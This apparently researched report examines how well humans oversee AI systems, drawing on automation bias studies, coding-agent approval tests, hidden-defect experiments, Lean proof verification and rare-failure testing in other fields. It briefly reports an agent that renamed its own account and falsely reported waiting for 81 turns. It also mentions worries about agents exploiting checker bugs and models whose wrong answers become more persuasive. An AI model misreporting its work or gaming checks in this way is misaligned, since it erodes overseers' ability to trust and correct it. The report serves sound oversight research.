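False alarms are also easier to avoid when a second look settles the question, as it did here. A benefits official who is told that 5% of proposals are wrong still has to find out which ones. Vicente and Matute acknowledge that earlier warnings often failed and that attempts to give people a more negative attitude to AI have not worked consistently. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* reports one such attempt, a pilot with radiologists.

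A warning about a particular output could help more, because it gives people a reason to reject that output specifically. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested such warnings in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up trial with 72 physicians who had AI training. ChatGPT-5.1's suggestions again contained planted errors in three of six cases. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light. Both were based on the average of three other language models' ratings. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9 points.

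The score combines sound and altered cases, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from catching errors, or whether a poor rating ever made physicians abandon a good suggestion. The traffic light is in effect an automated second reviewer. It can't help with a mistake that the other models share, and physicians might come to rely on it instead of checking the suggestion.

### Training

The trial with 44 physicians is weak evidence against training. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) points out that every participant had taken the course, so the trial shows that training did not prevent the harm, but it does not show whether training reduced it. A comparison group of untrained physicians, given the same planted errors, would have answered that.

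In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 medical students a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then had them rank possible diagnoses for a case before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Both groups reported more influence from the AI than students whose accuracy didn't change, so they had noticed its influence but apparently couldn't tell whether it was helping. This is a problem for any course that relies on people sensing when the AI has misled them.

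Training may need to teach people where errors are likely to be missed, rather than general lessons about AI. In Gaube and colleagues' X-ray experiment, wrong advice was especially damaging in two cases where the abnormality lay behind the heart or at the top of a lung, where doctors are known to overlook things. A course could teach radiologists to check those places regardless of the AI's advice. Gaube and colleagues suggest letting doctors practise on selected cases that reveal a system's strengths and weaknesses before they use it.

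This kind of training on known failures seems more promising than a general course, and Sterz and colleagues cite studies in which practice on known errors helped. But none of the experiments above compared people who had practised on a system's typical errors with people who had not. An experiment that did should also include kinds of error the training left out. If Marta, the invented welfare official, learns to look for misread payslips, she may catch more of those but check less carefully for missing documents. She could also become more suspicious of payslips and reject more correct awards.

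Job experience can't be assumed to replace training either. Passport officers decide every day whether two photographs show the same person. In *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), officers compared photographs with people standing in front of them and accepted 14% of the photographs that showed someone else. Some officers were very accurate, but accuracy was unrelated to how long they had worked or how much training they had received. Training courses are the usual remedy for such errors, yet *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?* found only one earlier published evaluation of a professional course, from the 1970s.

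### A second reviewer

Adding a second person looks like the most dependable remedy, because it doesn't require anyone to become more skilled. How much it helps depends on whether the two people miss the same errors. If each misses a share m of the wrong outputs, the share that both miss is

m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 when one person's misses are unrelated to the other's and 1 when both miss exactly the same errors.

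Marta catches 30 of 50 wrong awards and rejects 30 of 950 correct ones. Suppose the office adds a second reviewer with the same rates and lets either of them block an award, much as the AI Act's two-person rule does for biometric matches. The table assumes that their false alarms are as strongly correlated as their misses.

| Correlation, ρ | Wrong awards caught | Right awards rejected |
|---|---|---|
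| 0 | 42 of 50 | 59 of 950 |
| 0.5 | 36 of 50 | 45 of 950 |
| 1 | 30 of 50 | 30 of 950 |

With the earlier costs of €1,000 for a missed error and €100 for a wrongful override, Marta's review was worth €27 per proposal. Her colleague's review adds about €9 if their mistakes are independent, €4.50 if their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, and nothing if the correlation is 1. If the office rejected an award only when both officials agreed, and their mistakes were independent, false alarms would almost vanish, but the pair would catch only 18 of the 50 wrong awards, fewer than Marta alone.

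Two people's misses can be correlated even if they never speak to each other, because some errors are hard for everyone. Suppose 25 of the 50 wrong awards are obvious, and each official catches all of those but only five of the 25 subtle ones. Each still catches 30. But both will miss about 16 of the subtle errors, so together they catch about 34, not the 42 expected if their misses were independent. Multiplying the two miss rates therefore overestimates how many errors the pair will catch.

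Two reviewers' errors become more correlated when they see the same AI output, which can anchor both on the same wrong answer, or when they see each other's decisions. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar pairs of faces were. Some first saw a decision on whether the faces matched, which they believed came from either a computer or a person. The decision influenced their ratings equally in both cases. If Marta's colleague can see that she has approved an award, his approval partly repeats hers.

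Combining independent judgments helps people identify faces. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* reports that averaging the answers of two or three experts gave better results than relying on one, especially when the experts worked in different ways. In *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, Carragher and Hancock (2026) had people do the same face-matching task three times. Combining one person's three answers improved accuracy, but combining answers from different people improved it more.

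The order of reviews also matters. Australia's passport office uses face-recognition software to find applicants who already hold a passport under another name. The software lists the most similar faces in its database, review staff look for a match, and specialist examiners investigate the cases they flag. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested both groups on lists of eight faces. Review staff were right 48% of the time, the same as untrained people, while examiners were right 69% of the time. Half of the lists contained a match, far more than in their actual work, and people tend to miss more matches when matches are rare.

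The examiners can correct the review staff's false alarms, but they never see the frauds that the review staff miss. If the first stage caught 50% of frauds and the second confirmed 70% of those, the office would catch 35%. To raise the catch rate, it would have to send examiners some of the cases that review staff had cleared. The test included only seven examiners, and their advantage could come from selection as much as from training. Either explanation, though, favours choosing a second reviewer with a high test score over one with many years in the job.

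## Can people oversee AI agents and systems that outperform them?

A benefits official can open the file that the AI system used and work out the award herself, but someone who supervises an AI agent can rarely redo the work. The agent has written a program or taken dozens of actions, and the supervisor sees a finished product and perhaps some passed tests. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that software developers struggle to review code that agents wrote, and that some treat test results as a guarantee that the code is correct.

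In long tasks, a mistake can also affect many later steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. A supervisor who read only those reports would have found nothing wrong.

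Wang and colleagues had an AI model annotate 95 failed runs. The typical error occurred about a fifth of the way through the run, long before anything visibly went wrong. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in most of those no agent acted on it. So in principle, a person reading the record could have caught many of these failures. But the annotator knew that every run had failed and was looking for the reason, which is much easier than deciding whether anything is wrong.

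### Approving actions one at a time

Coding agents often ask the user's permission before they run a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of these requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this figure doesn't measure competence any more than the override rates of doctors or judges do. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, perhaps because they find it easier to judge whether a plan matches what they want than to judge a single command.

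Anthropic also ran a seeded-error test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not what it measured. Only 143 (13.6%) rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) proposes, as a hypothesis for future studies, that developers review requests less closely as the number of requests grows, and these figures are consistent with that. Alternatively, the testers who got through 50 requests may have been those who clicked quickly from the start.

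The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so a developer at work might do better. Anthropic was also arguing for its own product, an automated classifier that approves or blocks commands in the user's place. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the testers. Still, 13.6% is so low that user approval would be a poor safeguard even after a large correction.

The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers rejected six of the 116 it missed. A person and the classifier together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than the classifier alone. If the testers' misses had been independent of the classifier's, the testers would have rejected about 16 of the 116. As with two human reviewers, some errors seem hard for both to catch.

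In August 2026 Anthropic made the classifier the default on several paid plans, though it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Many users had already stopped reviewing every step. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which experienced users more often let the agent proceed without asking but also interrupted it more often. They had moved from reviewing each output to monitoring the agent as it worked. The study doesn't establish whether they interrupted at the right moments.

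*From Delegation to Action Approval* suggests making mistakes reversible, so developers don't have to catch every one in advance. This would help with a deleted file if the system keeps a copy, but it helps less once the agent has sent a message or a payment, or when its plan is at fault. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state to an earlier point would have been enough in 35 of their 95 runs.

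### Finished code with a hidden defect

The most detailed study of how people check an agent's finished work is *Looks Fine to Me*, from October 2026. Its 36 participants, who all knew some Python, completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. On two tasks the agent's code was correct, on two it visibly failed the supplied tests, and on the other two it had a defect that those tests did not detect. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent before submitting their work.

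They fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39%. The study separates three things that people might mean by good oversight:

- Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they have checked, which the researchers measured with ratings of confidence and thoroughness.
- Behavioural oversight is what people can be seen to do, such as rereading the requirements or running extra tests.
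- Effective oversight is whether they find the defect and fix it.

Participants' confidence and checking were poor indicators of whether they had found and fixed a defect. In 34 of the 43 cases where participants missed or failed to fix a defect (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Nearly all of them had also done some checking of their own (see table).

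| What participants did | Hidden defects, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made at least one check beyond the supplied tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed the other two defects without a targeted check, which brings the total to 28.

In one task, the program had to add up a member's charges, and the hidden defect was that it ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't reveal this, and neither would a sensible test with a cancelled charge. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero. Many participants never ran a test like that. They repeated an existing example or asked the agent to check its own code, so they relied on the agent to think of what might be wrong. In five cases, participants produced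 output that revealed the defect but misread it.

Better programmers fixed more of the hidden defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference. An employer choosing someone to oversee a coding agent should probably give more weight to programming skill than to experience with the tool.

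Some measures of behaviour differed between success and failure. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 on the others, but some of the extra time must have gone into the repair itself. They also spent a larger share of their time on the successful tasks not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Software that treated inactivity as inattention would therefore have underrated some of the best reviewers. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably distinguish success from failure.

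After three tasks, participants learned which of their solutions had been right. They then fixed 51% of hidden defects, up from 28%. They were no more likely to make extra checks, but more of their checks addressed the right risk, and they interpreted the results better. Some of this improvement may have come from practice, and some from now expecting a trap. An overseer at work would get neither benefit, because they seldom find out which approvals were wrong.

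A visible failure may also make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 (9%) when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and the researchers call the comparison suggestive. If the pattern is real, errors in a reliable system may be especially easy to miss, because almost all of them follow a long run of correct outputs.

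The overall figure of 39% depends on the choice of tasks, so it shouldn't be taken as a general catch rate for programmers. Among participants, 92% missed the hardest defect and only 25% missed the easiest. The tasks were also short, and one participant admitted to making less effort because the stakes felt low. Programmers on a real project have more reason to be careful, but they also have far more code to read.

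### Better records of the agent's work

If people don't know where to look, a clearer record of what the agent did might help. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested this with an agent that finds information on the web. Twelve employees of a technology firm each judged eight of its answers, half of them wrong. They saw the usual list of steps and screenshots for every answer, and for four answers they also saw the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, each linked to the relevant evidence.

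Accuracy rose from 73% with the old display to 77% with the new one, which the researchers do not regard as a meaningful improvement. Their published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display, so the whole difference came from false alarms, which fell from two to none. Participants who found an error did so faster with the new display, in 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they missed one, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7, up from 3.6 with the old display.

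One likely reason is that the new display put a green tick beside each requirement the agent had recorded as met, even when the agent was wrong. In an earlier round, participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had followed a reasonable process. As in the experiments on explanations, a plausible account of the work could persuade people without helping them check the result. With 12 participants, though, the study was too small to rule out that the new display improves detection somewhat.

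### When the AI is usually right and the person isn't

The participants in these studies could in principle have done the work themselves, but people now oversee some tasks that they could not do. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 420 online participants with GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, on the same questions, which tested expert knowledge, fact-finding, reading long documents and detecting deception. The AI got 68.9% of the questions right, while the majority answer from several people was right on 49.9%.

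Complementarity, where a person and an AI together outperform either alone, requires them to make different mistakes. In this study, people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even always choosing the correct answer when either had it would have scored about 78%. The best method tested, which used the confidence of each to choose between them, reached 69.3%. The study was too small to distinguish this 0.4-point gain over the AI alone from chance. The AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence was little use for deciding when to consult a person.

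Xu and colleagues also tested whether help from the AI would make people more accurate on the questions it was least sure about. Participants saw its two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about level with the AI's 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 points on questions the AI had answered correctly and a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on those it had got wrong. The questions it had answered correctly were a minority, but they accounted for about two-thirds of the total improvement.

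Another method split each question into parts and asked people mainly about the parts where the AI's confidence was low. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts but did not improve deception detection. When the task was to judge whether an AI in a conversation was behaving suspiciously, the model split up the topic of the conversation, such as gardening advice, and none of its questions covered the suspicious behaviour. An overseer who relies on the AI to select what to check can miss an error in the same way.

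On one of the three sets of deception questions, people slightly outperformed the AI, 83% to 82%. They were better than the AI at noticing attempts to manipulate someone but worse at noticing technical threats. All the participants were laypeople, and specialists might have corrected far more of the AI's answers on specialist questions. But a stronger model would make fewer errors, and those would probably be harder to find. Researchers also found in 2024 that training a language model on human approval can make its wrong answers more convincing to the people who judge them.

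### Accepting a proof that nobody has followed

A reviewer can sometimes accept work without understanding it. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step against the rules of logic. A day later, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement by Lean's users and developers, certified the proof as correct. KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) noted that nobody had yet understood the proof.

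The community applied four questions from a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

1. Is the statement correct? Lean's main library, Mathlib, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted, so Alpöge could not have worded it to suit his proof.
2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same file.
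3. Does the code prove that statement and not some other one? Two independent tools confirmed that it does.
4. Is the proof valid? Several independent checking programs accepted it.

In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) used Claude Code, an AI agent, to run many of the tests that checked the proof's 175,187 modules. The agent's involvement matters little here, because anyone with a powerful enough computer can repeat the tests with different software, without relying on the agent's results.

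The checking programs need scrutiny too. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), the Lean developer Joachim Breitner recalls that AI models became very good at finding bugs during 2026, and that people discovered a spate of them in Lean's core and other checkers. Some worried that an agent might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner has not seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to, but he built a checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof. It was one of the programs that accepted the Riemann proof.

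### What a person still has to understand

With a checker like this, people need to understand the statement, but not the 17 million lines, and have good reason to trust the checker. Understanding the statement was manageable for the Riemann hypothesis, but statements can be wrong in small ways. Buzzard's example on Xena is a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. His version looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

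An expert would notice that at once. Other statements are much harder to read. One formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond those in Mathlib. OpenAI published 290 mathematical results with Lean code in October 2026, and in about 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did, but a manager who heard only that a result came with Lean code could easily have approved a theorem that no computer had checked.

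Programmers face the same difficulty when they review a description of what code should do. Reading AI-written code takes a long time, so some researchers propose that people instead review short "assertions", each about a line long, that specify what must be true of a program's output. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to each judge ten assertions that language models had written for small functions. The programmers were right about 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. That is a catch rate of 49% and a false-alarm rate of 26%, which gives a d′ of about 0.6. They were equally confident in both cases, at about 4 out of 5. Plain-English explanations did not improve their judgments overall.

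One assertion in the paper concerns a function that should report whether any two numbers in a list are close together. The assertion skips every pair of equal values to avoid comparing a number with itself. This means it also skips separate entries that are identical, which are as close together as numbers can be. The mistake is in one short line and is easy to miss.

These were ordinary programmers who had about five minutes for each assertion, whereas specialists had vetted the Riemann statement before the proof existed. The comparison suggests that reviewing a specification instead of the work makes oversight easier only if somebody competent spends substantial time on the specification.

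### Why most approvals have no such checker

A proof checker works because mathematicians can state exactly what they want to prove and everything relevant to the answer is inside the formal system. Neither is true of most decisions that overseers approve. Employers can't write down a complete definition of the best applicant. Whether a command is dangerous depends on what the user wanted and what the files are worth. Anthropic's classifier has to estimate this, and it let through 11% of the planted commands, so its approval is evidence of safety, not proof. The supplied tests in *Looks Fine to Me* were reliable but covered only part of what the program had to do.

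Computers can check a growing range of work, at least in mathematics. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In 2026 an AI produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Similar methods could check the parts of ordinary decisions that follow fixed rules. In the invented welfare office, a program could confirm that each award follows from the benefit formula and the recorded income. Marta would still have to find out whether the recorded income is right, whether a document is missing and whether the claimant lives alone.

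## How do other fields test people who watch for rare failures?

Airports, hospitals, airlines and nuclear plants have long tested people whose job is to notice rare events. All of them face what psychologists call the prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. An official who checks a system that is wrong 5% of the time would probably catch a larger share of its errors if it were wrong half the time.

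### Why rare things get missed

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Volunteers searched for a tool in cluttered pictures, somewhat like X-rays of baggage, and could look for as long as they wanted. They missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

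In signal detection terms, the volunteers might have become worse at telling targets from clutter (a lower d′) or more reluctant to report a target (a higher criterion). In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that the criterion accounts for nearly all of the change. It rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations when targets were rare, while d′ did not reliably change. Professionals were affected about as much as novices. The true shift is probably smaller than 1.8, because small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

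Researchers still disagree about why people miss rare targets. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* attributes the misses to lapses of attention, while *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) attributes many of them to hasty responses that people correct when given the chance. The cause matters to employers because a reluctant official needs different instructions, a distracted one needs shorter shifts, and a hasty one needs a way to correct responses.

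Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift in experiments that told people after every picture whether they had been right. Overseers seldom get such feedback at work, so laboratory figures may exaggerate the effect for them. In some sorting tasks without feedback, when clear examples become rare, people do the opposite and start to count borderline ones. A welfare official might likewise begin to reject awards that are merely odd once the system makes fewer real mistakes.

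### The same cancers in the clinic and in a test

The best evidence from a workplace comes from Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. Over nine months they inserted 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists at a US hospital. The radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising an inserted case. If a radiologist tried to file an abnormal report on one, a message explained that the case was part of the study. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in one session of about three hours.

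| | In the clinic (about 1% cancers) | In the test session (50% cancers) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Normal mammograms flagged | 20% | 27% |

Each of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic was found by at least one of the six radiologists, and seven were found by all six. The session had a different number of cancers from the clinic, and everyone also knew it was a study. Evans and colleagues doubt that motivation explains the gap, because the radiologists should have tried harder when they thought the patients were real. From the averages in the table, d′ is about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the session, so the radiologists may also have been better at telling cancers from normal cases in the session. With only 50 cancers, the difference in d′ could be chance.

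A test in which half the items are wrong will therefore tend to overstate the share of errors an overseer catches. Marta, the invented welfare official, has a d′ of 2.1 and a criterion of 0.8 at work. Suppose a test with 50 wrong awards in 100 lowers her criterion to zero and leaves her skill unchanged. She would now catch 43 of the 50, and her manager might conclude that she catches 85% of errors when she catches 60% at work. The test would also overstate her false alarm rate, because she would flag 15% of correct awards instead of 3%.

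Matching the overall failure rate may not be enough, because how well people spot a target also depends on how often that kind of target appears. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An overseer who catches most of a system's common mistakes may be much worse at catching a kind that occurs once a year.

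### Who sets the tests and what happens after failure

Four established practices deal with these problems in different ways. The table lists the simulator checks for pilots and reactor operators separately because their rules differ.

| Practice | Who sets the test | How often | What counts as passing | After failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat image projection (airport X-ray screeners) | The airport, under aviation security rules | During live shifts, with an evaluation every six months | Catching a minimum share of fictional weapons | Retraining, then an image test before returning to work |
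| PERFORMS (UK breast-screening readers) | The University of Nottingham, for the national screening programme | Two sets of cases a year | Not scoring significantly below other readers | Further training and support |
| Simulator checks (EU airline pilots) | The airline and authorised examiners, under EU rules | Every six months | Completing set manoeuvres within fixed tolerances | No airline flying until the pilot passes a retest |
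| Simulator checks (US reactor operators) | The plant, under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Every year, plus a written exam every two years | Completing the critical tasks in each scenario | No licensed duties until retraining and a retest |
| Human-factors validation (US medical devices) | The manufacturer, with review by the Food and Drug Administration | Before sale, and again after changes that affect critical tasks | No unacceptable risk from users' mistakes | The manufacturer changes the device or its instructions and tests again |

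### Fictional weapons in real baggage

Threat image projection is the closest existing practice to planting errors among an AI system's outputs. An airport X-ray machine adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a real passenger's bag. When the screener flags an item as suspicious, the display immediately shows whether it was fictional. If it was, the image disappears and the screener inspects the bag again; otherwise, staff search the bag. The machine records a hit or a miss for each fictional item. Unlike AESIA's forced errors, these images appear during live work, typically in 1% to 4% of bags.

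*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), as retained in UK law, combines this kind of monitoring with formal exams. Screeners who operate X-ray equipment must pass a standardised image test before they start and again at least every three years. Those who fail to recertify, normally within three months, lose their authorisation. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that at many airports, screeners whose hit rate on fictional weapons falls too low must also stop working until they have retrained and passed an image test.

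How many planted items does a fair score require? Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, answered this with 1.2 million responses from 728 screeners at a European airport. They measured reliability, the share of the variation between people's scores that reflects real differences and not luck. About 100 fictional weapons per screener gave a reliability of 0.7 when the images were hard enough. That is adequate for comparing groups, but the usual advice is to require at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the person. The reliability of a longer or shorter test follows from a standard formula, in which *r* is the original reliability and *k* is how many times as long the new test is:

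new reliability = k·r ÷ (1 + (k − 1)·r)

Doubling the test to 200 items raises its reliability from 0.7 to 0.82, while cutting it to one item lowers its reliability to about 0.02. If the welfare office planted errors in 3% of Marta's 1,000 monthly proposals, it would need nearly seven months to plant 200. Overseers may differ from one another more or less than screeners do, which would change the reliability figures.

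Screeners' scores on fictional weapons help predict whether they will catch real prohibited items. Buser and colleagues compared the scores with results from 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry such items through the checkpoint. Screeners caught 79% overall. A screener who scored one standard deviation above average had nearly 50% better odds of catching the item, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%. Earlier research had found a moderate correlation in one set of data and none in another.

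Hit rates were higher for the fictional weapons than in the covert tests, so a score of 90% doesn't mean that screeners would catch 90% of real weapons. One reason may be that some images look fake. In Riz à Porta and colleagues' study, 51 screeners judged that 34% of the images contained a visible flaw or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners may also come to recognize the images. Average scores at the airport Buser and colleagues studied rose over four years, and the researchers could not tell whether screeners had become more skilled or had just seen the same images before.

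The airport's records couldn't be used to calculate a false-alarm rate either, because they mixed mistaken alarms with justified ones, such as those for oversized bottles of liquid. People would at least notice an airport screener who stopped every bag, because a queue would form, but nobody may notice an office reviewer who flags everything.

Planted targets are meant to improve vigilance as well as measure it, but the evidence that they improve it is weaker. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce misses of rare targets, and only inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked. The bursts also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that, in simulated screening, planted targets did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each case.

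### Test sets for breast screening

Everyone who reads mammograms for the UK's screening programme must take part in PERFORMS. Each set has 60 cases, including normal ones and an unusually large number of difficult cancers (Chen, James and colleagues, 2023, *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance of breast screening*). Readers normally use their own equipment (University of Nottingham, *PERFORMS Scheme*) and decide which women to recall for more tests. The organisers then compare their answers with the known diagnoses. In 2021 the scheme added an optional set to help readers avoid unnecessary recalls, which had been increasing.

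PERFORMS test sets contain so many cancers that they can't show how many a reader misses at work, but they can still rank readers. In *How new readers perform as compared to more experienced readers* (Chen, 2016), 59 newcomers detected 72% of the cancers and 726 experienced readers detected 86%. Readers fail if they score significantly below their colleagues, so nobody would fail for missing a kind of cancer that everyone else missed too.

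The scheme has an unusual advantage because the programme also records how each reader performs on real patients. Under the NHS *Guidance for radiology and advanced radiographic practice*, the two should be compared every year. Chen, James and colleagues (2019), in *Can real-life screening performance be predicted by an individual’s PERFORMS data?*, compared them for 447 readers and found that those who detected many cancers at work had better test scores than those who detected few and also recalled more healthy women. The link is weak for individuals, with a correlation of about 0.18 between test scores and real cancer detection rates, where 1 would be a perfect match. But real detection rates depend partly on luck, because even a busy reader sees few cancers in a year. The readers with unusually low test scores also did significantly worse on real patients, so the test seems better at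 finding people who need help than at ranking the rest.

*Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection* found that, among 41 readers who used similar test sets, those who caught more of the test's cancers improved more at detecting cancer in real screening (a correlation of 0.69). Readers who wrongly recalled more of the test's healthy women also improved more, so some of the improvement may have come from a greater readiness to recall women rather than a better ability to recognize cancer.

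### Faults in a simulator

A simulator check tests whether people can notice a failure, understand it and act on it. In an airline check, the examiner might cut an engine during takeoff, just after the aircraft becomes too fast to stop on the runway. The pilots must keep the aircraft straight, climb, work through the right checklist and land, while the examiner compares their height, speed and heading with fixed limits. For a reactor crew, the instructor might simulate a coolant leak and a faulty gauge together and see whether the operators work out what is happening in time. This kind of exercise would have exposed the Three Mile Island operators' mistake, which a test of whether they noticed the alarm would have missed.

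Real emergencies are too rare to show whether pilots with better check results handle them better. The checks may also overstate readiness. In 2013 the NASA researcher Stephen Casner and colleagues tested airline pilots on emergencies in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots responded well when an emergency came in the form they had practised for their checks, but more slowly and much less consistently when it came unexpectedly. An overseer who knows that an exercise will contain a faulty output has a similar advantage to a pilot who expects the emergency.

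### Testing the device instead of the person

In human-factors validation, the manufacturer of a medical device shows that its intended users can use it safely. The manufacturer first lists the critical tasks, where a mistake could cause serious harm, such as setting the dose on an insulin pump. It then recruits representative users and gives them the training that real users would get. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance calls for at least 15 participants from each distinct user group. Participants do the tasks in a realistic setting without help. The manufacturer records every mistake and near miss and asks participants what went wrong.

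There is no minimum score. The manufacturer must fix the cause of each serious problem or justify why it can't reasonably reduce the risk further. If several nurses misread the same display, the display is at fault. An AI provider could treat oversight the same way. If 15 trained officials approve the same wrong award, more training is unlikely to help, and the provider should find out what information was missing from the screen.

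A test with 15 people is enough to reveal common mistakes but not rare ones. If each user has a 10% chance of making a certain mistake, the chance that at least one of the 15 makes it is 79% (1 − 0.9¹⁵). If each has a 1% chance, it is 14%. The test also can't show how well any particular nurse will use the device, or whether she will still be careful after a thousand uneventful shifts.

### Where AI oversight differs

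Guns change little from year to year, so an airport can build a library of weapon images and use it for a long time. If an airport uses threat image projection for on-the-job training, EU rules require at least 6,000 images of 1,500 different threat articles. Nobody can compile an equivalent library for an AI system, which may fail in ways its provider has never seen. A test built from known errors measures how well people catch those errors, and the results of the baggage game suggest that they will do worse on unfamiliar ones.

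Training people to recognise what is normal may help a little. In *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with 'targetless' search training*, novices learned to recognise 14 kinds of harmless item instead of specific threats, and could then search simulated baggage effectively. Unlike a weapon among clothes and toiletries, though, a wrong award can look exactly like a right one until somebody opens the claimant's file.

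AI systems also change more often than weapons or tumours do. An update to the welfare office's system could remove the payslip errors that Marta is good at catching and introduce others. If it arrived after four months, she would never reach 200 planted errors on one version. Aviation partly addresses this problem by requiring pilots to qualify separately for each type of aircraft. An office could likewise require a new test after a major update. But it would have to decide what counts as major, and even a small change to a model can have unexpected effects.

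Airports and screening programmes can also check their tests against reality better than most employers could. A biopsy confirms a cancer, and whoever packed the knife for a covert test knows it is there, whereas two competent officials may disagree about whether a claimant's award is wrong. Even if they agree, an office with two officials is too small to establish how well test scores predict performance on real cases, which took hundreds of readers and screeners in the other fields. It would have to pool its results with other offices that use the same version of the system.

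## What test would show that an overseer can catch the failures they answer for?

A convincing test would mix known wrong outputs into an overseer's ordinary work, at about the rate at which the AI system fails, and count how many the overseer rejects. To show with 95% confidence that the overseer catches more than 90% of one kind of error, a tester needs at least 29 examples of it, and the overseer has to catch them all.

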